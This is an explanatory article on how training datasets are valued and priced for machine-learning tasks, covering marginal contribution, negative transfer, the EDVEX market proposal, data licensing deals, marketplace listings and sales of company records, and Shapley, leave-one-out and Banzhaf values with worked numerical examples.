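# Valuing training data by what it adds to a task, and matching datasets to tasks before pricing

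## What it means for a dataset to be worth something to a task

In machine learning, data valuation means estimating how much a dataset contributes to a model's performance on a given task. The methods come largely from statistics and from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a joint gain among the people who produced it. They now matter commercially because companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots, license and buy datasets as well as collecting text from the open web. A developer deciding whether to license a medical archive wants to know in advance how much it would improve the model, and the archive's owner wants to know what price that improvement might bring.

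### Training and scoring a model

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters, and training is the process of adjusting them to fit a set of examples. The process needs a loss, a number that is large when the model's outputs are far from the examples and small when they are close. For a language model learning to follow instructions, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the reference answer, as *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) sets out. The gradient of the loss is the direction and size of the parameter change that would most increase it, so each training step goes the other way:

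$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss on a batch of training examples, and η for the learning rate, a small number that sets the length of the step. A training run repeats this step with fresh batches.

Language models are trained in two stages. Pretraining on a very large body of general text produces a base model. Post-training then adapts it with smaller, selected datasets, either by supervised fine-tuning, which continues training on worked examples of the desired behaviour, or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs.

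A model can reach a low loss on its training examples by memorising them, so developers hold back a test set that the model never trains on and use it to score the model. Sometimes test examples end up in the training data anyway. *OpenDataArena* (2025), a project of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, fine-tunes the same few models on more than 120 public datasets and compares the results. It also traced the sources of popular datasets and found that some contain benchmarks, which are standard public test sets. One mathematics collection includes problems from the Omni-MATH benchmark. Training on such a dataset can raise the model's score without making it any better at mathematics, and a buyer who went by the score would overpay.

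### Utility and marginal contribution

The valuer, whether that is the buyer, a marketplace or a third party, has to begin by fixing a target task: the task on which the buyer wants a model to improve, with its test data and its score. A utility function then gives every possible set of training data a number. In the standard form, which *LAVA* (2023) states before proposing an alternative, it is a learning procedure followed by a score:

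$$V(S) = \text{score}(A(S))$$

We measure V by training a model on the data S with the procedure A and recording its test score. A covers many choices, including the base model and the length of training. Training also involves chance, so two runs on the same S can give different scores, and a single run gives only a noisy estimate of V.

The marginal contribution of a dataset D is the change in utility when the buyer adds it to the data already held:

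$$V(S \cup \{D\}) - V(S)$$

How much a dataset is worth depends on the task, the data the buyer already has, and the model. Suppose a bakery in an office district trains a simple model to predict the next day's sales from the weekday and the weather, and the forecast is close enough to be useful on 70 percent of test days. A bakery in a seaside resort offers ten years of its own sales records. The resort is busiest on Sundays, when the office district is empty, so a model trained on both sets of records predicts Sunday sales somewhere between the two. If the forecast is now useful on only 62 percent of test days, the marginal contribution of the resort's records is −8 percentage points. The same records may be the best data the office bakery could buy if it wants to forecast sales at a branch it is planning on the resort's seafront. They would add almost nothing to that task, though, if it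 already had the records of the café next door to the resort bakery. Even for the original task, the harm depends on the model. A more flexible model with an extra input for the town can learn a separate Sunday pattern for each town and still use both sets of records to learn how much rain reduces sales.

Experiments support each of these points, including the dependence on the task. Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A helps B while B hurts A*, generated eight types of exercise from one collection of neuroscience papers and fine-tuned language models on different mixtures, always with 6,000 examples in total. For a model with 32 billion parameters, replacing an average exercise type with definitions raised accuracy on multi-step questions by 5.3 percentage points. Using critiques of research methods instead lowered that accuracy by 9.7 points. The benefit did not go both ways, since adding multi-step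 questions to a mixture lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.9 points. Because the total was fixed, adding one type displaced some of the others, so these figures measure the effect of substituting data, which differs slightly from the effect of buying additional data.

This kind of harm is called negative transfer, and it is common. *When More is Less* (2023) found that adding an outside dataset lowered accuracy on the worst-served group of cases in 43 percent of the tasks it examined, and in 51 percent when the total amount of data was held constant. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) describes a hospital that has used up its own patient records and could add records from any of 11 other hospitals, but none of them is guaranteed to improve the model for its own patients.

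The gradient gives some idea of why. Zeng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Convex Dataset Valuation for Post-Training*, consider a single training step on a candidate dataset and ask how far the loss on the target task falls. To a first approximation the answer is

$$\eta\,\langle g_{\text{target}},\, g_D\rangle$$

the learning rate times the dot product of the two gradients, one computed on the target task and one on the candidate. The product is positive when the gradients point broadly the same way, near zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they oppose each other, in which case the step that fits the candidate data makes the model worse at the target task. The formula holds for one small step. Over a full run the gradients change, and other datasets pull on the same parameters.

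Changing the model can alter a dataset's worth as much as changing the task. *OpenDataArena* fine-tuned two base models on AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, a large collection of worked solutions. The average mathematics score rose by 58.5 points for Llama 3.1 and by 37.7 for Qwen2.5. Llama gained more because it started much lower, and the fine-tuned models finished within three points of each other. But a low starting point does not always mean a larger gain. LIMO, a set of 817 examples, is based on the idea that a model acquires its abilities in pretraining and needs only a few good examples afterwards, yet fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on it lowered the mathematics score.

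The best dataset for a task can also change with the model. *OpenDataArena* ranked 23 datasets for Qwen2.5 and for its successor, Qwen3. In mathematics the two rankings correlated at 0.90, where 1 would mean identical rankings. On general tasks the correlation was −0.32, and the dataset ranked first for Qwen2.5 came twentieth for Qwen3. The team attributes this to the newer model having already learned most of what the general datasets could teach it.

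Two generations of a model differ in many ways at once, so Liu, Yin and Han (2026), in *Useful to Whom?*, varied only the model's width. They trained a narrow image classifier and one twice as wide on each of two fixed image sets, one easy and one varied. At 65 images per class, the narrow network did better when trained on the varied images and the wide one when trained on the easy images. Choosing the set that was better for the narrow network lowered the wide one's accuracy by about 3 points, or a tenth. On a larger collection at full image resolution, varying the width fourfold barely changed how the two kinds of training set compared, so the effect is far from universal.

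A dataset's value to a task depends partly on the data the developer already has. *An Instrumental Value for Data Production and its Application to Data Pricing* (Ai, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) describes a developer who wants the *New York Times* archive for a system that answers questions from news. The archive adds less if the developer already has the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, because their coverage overlaps. This redundancy makes datasets worth less together than the sum of their separate values. Quantity has a similar effect on single examples. *Beta Shapley* (2021) observes that one more example changes almost nothing once the training set is large.

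### Score, money, price and share

To value a dataset in money, a buyer has to know how much a gain in score is worth to it. *A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2018) presents a design for a data market built around a logistics company that wants to forecast demand and shops that sell minute-by-minute counts of passers-by. The company cannot tell which shop's counts would help, but it knows that running 10 percent over or under capacity costs it $10,000 a week, so it can offer $1,000 for each percentage point of forecasting accuracy.

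Suppose the shops' counts together raise accuracy by 3 points. This is the improvement in score, and its money value to the company is $3,000. The price is what the company pays. If the price is $1,800, the company is $1,200 better off. Economists call this remainder the buyer's utility, which is different from the utility function V. A contributor's share is the part of the $1,800 that goes to one shop.

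Any of these can change while the others stay the same. The same 3 points might be worth far more to a hedge fund, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, and the fund might pay extra to be the only customer. Agarwal and colleagues also assume that every point is worth the same to a given buyer, which is convenient but surely wrong for a firm that needs, say, 95 percent accuracy before it can use a forecast at all. The price depends on bargaining, rival offers and how easily data can be copied. *A Survey on Data Markets* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) stresses that a seller can copy data at almost no cost and sell it to many buyers, who can all use it at once. The survey treats dividing revenue among contributors as a separate problem from pricing. It has to be separate, because if two shops on one street count the same pedestrians, each shop's data adds almost nothing once the other's is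 included, but the revenue still has to be divided between them.

### Prices set before the task

V is undefined without a target task, because there is no test set to produce a score. A seller can still set a price for the dataset, and it may be a sensible one that covers costs or matches what competitors charge, but it isn't based on measured value. *Theory-guided relational learning for data product pricing* (2026) accordingly treats predicting market prices and measuring usefulness for a task as two lines of research.

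Properties of the data alone do not determine what it is worth to a task. *Data Market Platforms* (2020) describes two datasets that are identical except that one has more missing entries. If both solve the buyer's problem equally well, the missing entries do not matter, even though most people would pay more for the complete dataset. Size is not a reliable guide either. In the image-classification experiments in *How Much Is a Dataset Worth?* (2026), small, well-chosen subsets outperformed large, poor ones at every training budget.

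Ai and colleagues give a small example of how the value of data depends on the task. A buyer wants to predict the sum of two unknown quantities, β₁ + β₂, and without any data the prediction has a variance of 2. The seller holds two noisy measurements, one of β₁ + 3β₂ and one of 3β₁ + β₂. The average of the two measurements lowers the variance to 2/17, as far as having both in full would, while their difference leaves it at 2. For a buyer who wanted to predict β₁ − β₂, the difference would be as useful as both measurements and the average would be worthless, so no single price for the average reflects its value to both buyers.

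*LAVA* raises the practical objection that buyers and sellers often have to value data before anyone has chosen the learning procedure, and it proposes a method that does not need one. The stable mathematics rankings in *OpenDataArena* give this some support. So does Siboni and Rostami's finding that their estimates of which exercises help which tasks agreed closely between two families of models, with a correlation of 0.88. Valuers can perhaps leave the model unspecified, at least in some fields. But *LAVA* still compares the data with validation examples from the task, and nothing in these results suggests a way to leave the task unspecified as well. Zeng and colleagues are more cautious. They treat their values only as a ranking of candidates for one task and one training set-up, and do not assume that a price carries over to another.

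### The EDVEX proposal

If data has value only in relation to a task, a market could start with the task. In *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, Jia, Oala and colleagues (2025) propose such a market, the Equitable Data-Value Exchange (EDVEX). Their main concern is fairness. From a survey of 73 public data deals, they argue that nearly all the money goes to companies that collect data and hardly any to the people who create it. They partly blame how data marketplaces charge, because one-time fees, subscriptions and payments per query don't reflect what the data does for a particular buyer.

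EDVEX starts from a developer's description of a task. The platform looks for datasets that might suit the task and tests them in a sandbox, a controlled setting where small models train on samples of each candidate. It uses the changes in score to extrapolate how much the developer's full-sized model would gain from the full dataset, then ranks the candidates and recommends the best ones, individually or as a bundle. The owners of the bundled datasets form what Jia and colleagues call a dynamic data union, a group that comes together for one task.

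Pricing begins only after the sandbox estimates are ready. Developers might use those estimates to bid for the bundle, or the price might follow directly from the estimated gain. A developer could also pay the union an upfront sum plus a percentage of later revenue. The union then divides the proceeds according to how much each member's data contributed to the estimated gain, so the platform needs reliable records of where each piece of data came from and how the developer used it.

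Bidding looks like the sounder of the two ways to set a price, because the sandbox can estimate a gain in score but not what a point is worth to the developer. Extrapolation is the bigger risk. In the market that Agarwal and colleagues designed, the marketplace trains the model, the buyer receives only predictions, and the charge depends on the measured improvement. An EDVEX developer would instead pay upfront, based on a forecast from small models and samples. If the forecast is wrong, the ranking, the price and every member's share will be wrong too.

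Jia and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether the trials can scale to millions of datasets at a tolerable cost, or how to describe a dataset well enough to match it to a task without giving away what the buyer would be paying for. They also acknowledge that contributors might tailor their data to the sandbox's measure at the expense of real quality, and that owners of easily replaced data might still undercut one another until it sells for very little. The paper, written for the position-paper track of NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, contains no implementation or pilot.

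## How training data is priced today

Developers already spend heavily on training data without an exchange like EDVEX. The largest purchases are private contracts between an AI company and whoever controls a big collection, while smaller datasets sell through online marketplaces. Since 2025, a market has also grown for the internal records of companies, many of them defunct. Buyers and sellers set prices by bargaining, bidding or looking at what others charge.

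### Licensing deals

Jia and colleagues based their complaint about fairness on 73 deals that were public by 2025. OpenAI was the buyer in 24 of them, and news was the most common material, ahead of images and academic publishing. Neither side disclosed an amount in 57 of the deals. Another 15 total $677.3 million, and only a rate per book was disclosed for the last one.

The total is a rough lower bound. It includes all five years of News Corp's $250 million agreement with OpenAI, which makes up 37 percent of the total, but only one year of the $60 million that Google pays Reddit annually. Where press reports gave a range, Jia and colleagues used the lower end. They also warn that many contracts are confidential and that their list is skewed towards large, English-language and American deals. However, four of the 73 entries, including the *New York Times*'s case against OpenAI, are in litigation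 and hardly count as sales.

Most disclosed prices are lump sums. Microsoft paid the academic publisher Taylor & Francis $10 million, and an unnamed technology company paid Wiley $44 million. The News Corp agreement is similar because the parties fixed the amount in advance for the whole period. The developer owes the same amount however many models it trains on the articles, and whether or not the models improve. Jia and colleagues found no sign that payments under such news contracts rise with use, retraining or later revenue.

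Recurring payments suit a source that keeps producing new material. Besides Reddit's $60 million a year, the survey lists access to posts on X at $2.5 million a year. It labels only three deals as recurring, and Reddit's is not one of them, so the true number is probably a little higher. A yearly fee gives the developer a chance to stop paying for data that turns out to be useless. Developers have not published the results of any tests they run on the data before renewing.

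Usage-based pricing charges buyers for each download, query or call to an API, an interface that lets one program request data from another. This works well for live information such as share prices, but poorly for training, because a developer can download a dataset once and train on it any number of times.

Six of the 73 deals mention sharing revenue with the people who made the data. The only public figure among the six is $2,500 per book, in a deal with the publisher HarperCollins. This is a flat sum, so it does not depend on the developer's revenue or the book's effect on the model.

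The buyer's task may have had little effect on the price in Shutterstock's early contracts. According to the Reuters report *Inside Big Tech's underground race to buy AI training data*, Meta, Google, Amazon and Apple each agreed in the months after ChatGPT's release to pay between $25 million and $50 million to use hundreds of millions of images, videos and music files, or at most about 25 cents per file. The library's value to each company almost certainly differed, because they were building different models and already held very different collections, but the prices they agreed to were within a factor of two of one another.

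A licence also buys protection from lawsuits. Jia and colleagues note that Meta settled two privacy cases for $1.4 billion and $725 million, together about three times the disclosed value of all the data deals they found. A developer that fears a claim on that scale has good reason to pay for a licence even if the data would not improve its model's test scores. An outsider who sees only the price can't tell how much of it was paid for legal protection and how much for the data's usefulness to the model.

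None of the terms in the survey ties payment to a measured change in a model's performance, although researchers have designed schemes that would. Because 57 prices are undisclosed, such a clause could exist in private.

### Prices on data marketplaces

Marketplaces publish more, though still less than a shop normally would. *DaDaDa* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected the listings of 16,147 data products from nine marketplaces: Datarade, AWS Data Exchange, Snowflake, Databricks and five Chinese exchanges. The two largest categories are financial data and a combined category of retail, location and marketing data, so many of these products serve ordinary business analysis as well as machine learning.

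Only 4,929 of the products, or 30.5 percent, show an explicit price above zero. Another 6,706 are free, and buyers have to negotiate the price of 4,510. Nearly every product on the Zhejiang exchange has a price, while none on Databricks or the Shanghai exchange does.

| How the seller charges | Products | Where most prices fall |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription, for 12 months | 2,854 | $100 to $100,000 |
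| One-off payment | 1,450 | $10 to $10,000 |
| Per use | 627 | $0.01 to $100 |

These are asking prices. Public pages do not show discounts, custom contracts, or how many potential buyers saw the price and did not buy.

### Cost, income and comparison

Sun and colleagues borrow three standard pricing methods from property and company valuation. The cost approach bases the price on what it would cost to replace or reproduce the product. The income approach bases it on the money the product will bring in, and the comparison approach uses the prices of similar products.

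The resort bakery's ten years of sales records show why the cost approach gives so little guidance. The till produced them at almost no extra expense and copying them is free, but nobody could recreate them at any price. The cost approach could therefore value the records at almost nothing or impossibly high, depending on whether cost means the expense of producing, copying or replacing them.

Measured improvement would enter through the income approach. A buyer that knows what each point of accuracy is worth to it, like the logistics company, can use the estimated gain to calculate the most it should pay. Sun and colleagues reject this approach because a dataset earns different amounts in different uses and the seller can sell it many times. This is a real difficulty for the seller, but the problem is easier for a buyer with one task in mind because it only has to value the dataset for that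 task.

Sun and colleagues automate pricing by comparison. They trained several models to predict the logarithm of a product's listed price from its title and description, its category, the countries it covers, how often the seller updates it, how the seller charges and, where available, its size. They removed the names of the seller and the marketplace so that the models could not memorise who charges what. The best model was XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. On listings not used in training, it reached an R² of 0.833, meaning it accounted for about 83 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the price. Its average error corresponds to a factor of about 2.2, so it might predict $450 or $2,200 for a product listed at $1,000.

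Some of that accuracy comes from the pricing mode, which Sun and colleagues call the most significant influence on price. It shows whether a price is for one request or a year's subscription, which makes it easy to tell prices of cents from prices of thousands of dollars. A gradient-boosting model, a close relative of XGBoost, reached an R² of 0.779 without the text, 0.652 with the text alone, and 0.834 with everything together. Among products that charge in the same way, the description still affected the predictions more than any other field did.

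A harder test is to price products from a marketplace left out of the training data. Trained on eight marketplaces and tested on Snowflake, gradient boosting reached an R² of 0.741, and its average error grew to a factor of about 4.5. The paper reports a slightly higher R² for XGBoost, 0.744, but also a mean squared error 1.5 times that of gradient boosting. On the same test set, a larger squared error means a lower R², so at least one of the XGBoost figures must be wrong. R² may have been higher in the original test, at 0.83, because that test split the products at random. One seller has 644 products in the collection, and if their descriptions are similar, a random split puts near-copies in both the training and test sets.

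The seller's identity seems to affect price in its own right. *Theory-guided relational learning for data product pricing* predicts prices using a network that links products to their sellers, industries and marketplaces, and links through a shared seller carry the most weight in its predictions. The paper interprets this as consistent with buyers paying for reputation. It also reports that sellers often list broadly comparable products at prices that differ tenfold, so the market probably has not settled on what such data is worth.

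Comparison pricing still has advantages. It needs no training run or agreed task, so a seller can estimate a price before finding a buyer, and either side can check the estimate against public listings. It also accounts for the price of substitutes, which a measured gain leaves out. If a dataset would raise a company's profits by $1 million but an equally good substitute sells for $5,000, the company has no reason to pay more than $5,000. For data that many sellers can supply, such as business addresses, the going rate is probably close to the right price, however large the gain in score.

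Pricing by comparison can only reproduce prices that others have set. A high R² shows that the model's predictions agree with asking prices, and it would be just as high if every seller had made the same mistake. Comparison also produces the same price for a buyer who already owns a near-copy of the data and for one who owns nothing like it. If two datasets both cost $5,000, comparison doesn't help a buyer choose between them.

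### Internal company records

Some of the data that developers now want has little to be compared with. Spirit Airlines stopped flying in May 2026, and Google won the bankruptcy auction for its internal data with a bid of $10 million. Law360's *Google To Pay $10M For Spirit Airlines Data To Help AI Models* reports that Google will use the anonymised emails, chats and spreadsheets to improve its language models and other products. Google outbid Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with data. A winning bid is better evidence than an asking price, because the bidder has committed the money. But a bidder only has to offer enough to beat its rivals, so the data could be worth far more than $10 million to Google. It could also be worth less, if Google overestimated its value.

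Even the quantity of data was uncertain. Early reports put it at 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages, or about 1.7 cents per item. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026), a court filing released in November put it at 1.9 billion emails and 664 million Teams items. At those quantities, the price was 0.4 cents per item.

After the flight attendants' union objected, Google also agreed to exclude medical records, drug-test results, disciplinary files and identity documents, and to let an independent assessor review the removal of personal details. The price was still $10 million when a judge approved the sale in November, as Smalley reported in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* (2026). This is only weak evidence that the price didn't depend on the contents, because Google may never have wanted the excluded records. Still,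 there is no public sign that Google trained even a small model on a sample before it bid.

The sums for startups are smaller. Keelan Miskell, who closed his crypto company in 2026, received about $25,000 for its code and expected roughly $15,000 more for its files and messages. The broker, SimpleClosure, helps startups shut down and has handled more than 150 such deals since April. These figures come from *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026), a summary of the magazine's reporting. IBTimes UK's *Companies Are Selling Employees' Private Slack Messages and Emails to Train AI* (2026) describes six-figure sales. Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives* gives the maximum as $100,000 in one line and hundreds of thousands in another, which suggests that the reported prices are imprecise.

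Some buyers make offers before they can have examined much of the data. According to the Chinese news service 财联社 in *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), Mercor emailed the chief executive of the startup Warmly eight days after Warmly announced that HubSpot would acquire it. Mercor offered up to $300,000 for chats, code history, files and meeting transcripts, and he refused. Mercor presumably based the maximum on the kind of company and the kinds of records, which would make it in effect a comparison price.

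According to the same article, buyers hope to get records that together form a worked example of a job for an AI agent to learn from. For instance, a support ticket records that an employee cannot log in to a website, engineers discuss the cause in a chat, an email gives the solution, and the code history shows the repair. An agent would learn much less from any one of these alone, so the records may be worth more together than apart. A seller who prices the code and messages separately has no obvious way to charge for the connection between them.

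Demand for training data has grown quickly. Financial News (2026), a South Korean newspaper, cites a report that transactions through the data broker Protege rose from $30 million in 2025 to at least $100 million in 2026. Google has also invited Android developers to license their apps' code while keeping ownership, but it has not published the rates. Individuals can sell their personal data on Verb, a marketplace that Axios described in *Verb lets you sell your data to AI labs for training* (2026). Users set their own price with the help of an estimate from the platform. The estimate rises with the amount of data they share, but it can't reflect a particular buyer's task because any company may buy the data.

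Laws may soon limit the supply of training data. *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a bill in Washington state that would stop employers from selling workers' records, even with names removed. If other states passed similar laws, the archives that companies could still legally sell might become more expensive without becoming more useful.

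### Practice environments and expert-made data

Some of these archives are used to build reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated workplaces where an AI agent practises tasks. Surge AI, a data supplier, buys company records for this purpose. Nick Heiner, who leads that work, says one company's chat history can be worth more than another's chats, emails and calendars combined if the conversations are varied and deep. At least one large buyer therefore considers content as well as volume. But this is an expert's judgement of quality, and Surge AI has not published a formula for converting it into a price.

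Landymore, in *Your Former Employer Is Selling Your Slacks and Emails to Train AI*, mentions a report that Anthropic was considering spending $1 billion on simulated environments for training AI agents. We can't work out the price of a single environment from that total, or the price per point of improvement. Price should be easier to link to improvement for an environment than for a news archive, because an environment already scores the agent's attempts. A supplier could train a model in it and report how much the score rose. The buyer would still need to know whether the gain carried over to real work, and no supplier appears to have published a price that depends on whether it does.

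Developers also commission new examples from doctors, lawyers, programmers and other specialists. The cost approach suits this work better than old records, because the supplier has to pay for the experts' time and can set a price that covers it. But an hour of a surgeon's time costs the same whether the examples improve the model or only cover what it can already do. Contracts could include a bonus for measured improvement, though there seems to be no public example of one.

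A buyer choosing between these sources would want to see the same model trained on each, at the same cost, and tested on the same tasks. As of October 2026, no company had released tests comparing training on real company data with the alternatives, according to *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs*.

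## Leave-one-out values and Shapley values

When a buyer trains a model on several datasets, the valuer has to decide how much of the total gain in score to credit to each one. The simplest test is to remove one dataset, retrain, and see how far the score falls. This test works badly when datasets overlap, because removing either of two similar datasets may not lower the score.

Suppose a company's model answers 50 percent of its test questions correctly, and three sellers offer it datasets A, B and C. B is a copy of A, and C partly overlaps with both. The company trains a model on every combination, always together with the data it already has:

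| Datasets added | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| A | 60% |
| B | 60% |
| C | 55% |
| A and B | 60% |
| A and C | 62% |
| B and C | 62% |
| A, B and C | 62% |

### Removing one dataset

The leave-one-out value of dataset i is the utility lost when the valuer removes it from the full collection D:

$$V(D) - V(D \setminus \{i\})$$

Without A, the company still has B and C and scores 62 percent, so A's leave-one-out value is 0. B's is 0 for the same reason. Without C, the score falls to 60, so C's value is 2. These are the right numbers for a company that holds all three licences and is deciding which one to let lapse, since it can drop A and lose no accuracy. But if it dropped every dataset with a value of zero, it would drop both A and B, and its score would fall to 55 percent. The three values add up to 2 points, although the three datasets together raised accuracy by 12.

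### Averaging over every order

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide what a group of players earns together. For training data, it works as if the datasets arrived one at a time. Each gets credit for its marginal contribution on arrival, and its Shapley value is the average of that credit over every possible order. With three datasets there are six orders:

| Order of arrival | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
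|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| A, C, B | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 7 | 5 |
| Average | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3 |

Two groups brought the idea to machine learning in 2019. Ghorbani and Zou, in *What is your data worth?*, wanted a fair basis for paying people such as patients for their data. Jia, Dao and colleagues, in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, were working with a large American hospital to build a market where analysts would pay to train models on patients' records and the patients would share the money.

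Counting orders is the easiest way to understand the Shapley value, but the usual formula counts combinations instead:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)\big]$$

Here n is the number of datasets, S is any combination that leaves out dataset i, and |S| is the number of datasets in S. The binomial coefficient is the number of such combinations of that size. The formula therefore averages the marginal contributions within each size and then averages across sizes. A adds 10 points on its own, an average of 3.5 to one other dataset (0 to B and 7 to C), and 0 to B and C together. The average of 10, 3.5 and 0 is 4.5, as in the table.

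### The four axioms

Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- The values add up to the whole gain (efficiency). Here 4.5, 4.5 and 3 make 12.
- Two datasets that would add the same amount to every combination of the others have equal values (symmetry).
- A dataset that never changes the score has a value of zero.
- If the score is a sum of scores on separate tests, a dataset's value is the sum of its values on those tests (additivity).

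Leave-one-out values satisfy the last three axioms. A dataset that never changes the score has a value of zero, interchangeable datasets like A and B have equal values, and when scores are added together, each dataset's values add too. Ghorbani and Zou list only these three axioms and mistakenly state that leave-one-out values violate them. Leave-one-out values do violate efficiency, so the argument for preferring Shapley values depends on how much efficiency matters.

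This matters a great deal when dividing money. If the company pays $1,800 for the three datasets, Shapley values split it into $675 for A, $675 for B and $450 for C. Leave-one-out values, scaled up to the same total, would give all $1,800 to C, even though C improved the model least on its own. For deciding what to buy, though, there is no obvious reason for the values to add up to a particular total.

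A division that satisfies the axioms is not necessarily fair in the everyday sense, because the axioms depend only on scores. A and B earn the same even if one seller spent years collecting the data and the other copied it, which gives sellers a motive to list copies. The axioms also don't specify which utility function to use, and a different choice can change the ranking.

### Cutting the cost

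The company needed eight scores for its three datasets. For n datasets there are 2ⁿ combinations, which is about a million for 20 datasets and more than a billion for 30, and each one requires training a model. There are far more combinations if the valuer treats every example as a separate player, as much of the research does.

The standard remedy is to draw orders at random and average the marginal contributions. The estimate is right on average, but its accuracy depends on how much a dataset's contribution varies between orders. A's contributions have a standard deviation of 4.6 points. For a dataset that variable in a larger collection, an average over 100 random orders would typically be off by about half a point, and cutting that error by a factor of ten would take 100 times as many orders. C's contributions vary much less, so estimating its value to the same accuracy would take fewer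 orders.

Jia and colleagues give a number of orders that guarantees a chosen accuracy in the worst case:

$$m = \frac{2r^2 n}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}$$

In this formula, r is the range of possible scores, ε is the largest acceptable error over all the datasets combined, and δ is the accepted risk of exceeding it. Each order takes n training runs, so the total number of runs grows roughly with n² log n. With an accepted risk of 5 percent, going from 10 datasets to 100 multiplies that total by about 140. For 20 datasets and a score that could fall anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, a valuer who wanted to be 95 percent sure of a combined error below 5 points would need about 107,000 orders, or 2.1 million training runs. That is about twice as many runs as training on every combination would take. In practice, valuers draw far fewer orders and accept that they have no such guarantee.

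Ghorbani and Zou save further runs by stopping early. Each added dataset tends to change the score less, so once the score comes within a set tolerance of the full collection's score, the valuer stops training and credits the remaining datasets with zero. In the order A, C, B, accuracy reaches 62 percent after two datasets, so B gets its zero without another run. A loose tolerance causes errors, however. With a tolerance of 3 points, training would stop at 60 percent whenever A or B came first, and C, the only dataset that no other seller can match, would lose the 2 points it should have earned. Its value would fall from 3 to about 1.7, while the values of A and B would stay the same.

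Another method from Jia and colleagues, called group testing, uses each training run to help value every dataset. The valuer trains on many random combinations of datasets and compares the scores of those that include A but not C with the scores of those that include C but not A. With suitable weights, these comparisons give the difference between the Shapley values of A and C. The valuer can then calculate every dataset's value from such differences and the total gain. In theory this needs far fewer runs, about n(log n)². But *A Note on "Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value"* (Wang and Jia, 2023), co-written by the method's lead author, reports that several later studies found no visible advantage over sampling orders. Combinations that contain both datasets or neither give no information about the difference between them, and most random combinations from a large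 collection are of this kind. Sampling orders also measures marginal contributions directly, which keeps the estimates steadier when n is small.

Many of the same researchers published an exact shortcut for one simple model, the nearest-neighbour classifier, in a companion paper in 2019. This classifier doesn't train. It finds the stored examples most similar to a test case and takes a vote among their labels. Suppose it uses only the single nearest example, and three examples, from nearest to farthest, have the right label, the wrong label and the right label. The valuer starts with the farthest example, which decides the outcome only when it is alone, so its value is 1/3. Each nearer example has the same value as the one before it if their labels are both right or both wrong. Otherwise, its value differs by 1 divided by its position, counting from the nearest. The value goes up if its label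 is right and down if it is wrong. The middle example is therefore worth 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6, and the nearest is worth −1/6 + 1 = 5/6. The three values add up to 1, the score for getting this test case right.

Most of the computation is sorting the examples by distance, so the shortcut can handle very large collections. Because Shapley values are additive, the valuer can repeat the shortcut for every test case and average the results. The values are exact only for the nearest-neighbour classifier, so a buyer training a language model would be using them as a rough substitute. The values of a seller's examples also do not generally sum to the value the seller's dataset would have if it were treated as a single player.

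More recent methods try to avoid repeating the work for each new question. *Fast-DataShapley* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) trains a second model to predict how much each piece of training data contributed to a particular output, so that a service could pay its data providers for each answer. The second model still has to learn from many models trained on different combinations of the data. To reduce the computation, the method trains those models only briefly and groups similar examples. When it values an example, the examples in the same group count as individual players, and each other group counts as one player. With 100 examples in 10 equal groups, this reduces the number of combinations from 2¹⁰⁰ to 2¹⁹, or about half a million. In-Run Data Shapley avoids retraining by estimating contributions during a single training run.

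### Noise and the weighting of subsets

These calculations treat V as a fixed number, although it varies from one training run to the next. The Shapley value is sensitive to this variation because it gives every size of combination the same total weight, 1/n. There is only one combination of size zero and only one that contains all the other datasets, so a few training runs have a large effect on the result. If the run on A alone scored 3 points too high, A's Shapley value would rise by 1 point. With 20 datasets it would rise by 0.15 points, which is still a quarter of the average value of 0.6 if the datasets together add 12 points.

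Data Banzhaf, which Wang and Jia proposed in 2023, gives every combination the same weight instead. They argue that random variation in training can otherwise reorder the values from one calculation to the next. If a valuer had trained on all the combinations of 20 datasets, one run that scored 3 points too high by chance would change a dataset's value by about six millionths of a point. Semivalues are weighted averages of marginal contributions that satisfy the axioms other than efficiency. Wang and Jia proved that, among all semivalues, the Banzhaf value tolerates the largest errors in the scores before two data points swap places in the ranking.

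Banzhaf values are also easy to estimate. A's value is the average score of the combinations that include A minus the average score of those that don't, so every run contributes to the value of every dataset. In the example these averages are 61 and 56.75, so A's value is 4.25.

*Beta Shapley* addresses a different kind of noise. In a large training set, random variation between runs can easily hide the tiny effect of one more example. The method therefore lets the valuer put more weight on small combinations, where effects are larger. Two parameters of the beta distribution control how steeply the weight falls as combinations get larger. Setting both to 1 gives the ordinary Shapley value, and setting them to 4 and 1 puts two thirds of the weight on what a dataset adds when the buyer has bought nothing else.

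| Method | Weight on contributions to 0, 1 and 2 other datasets | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Shapley | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 12 |
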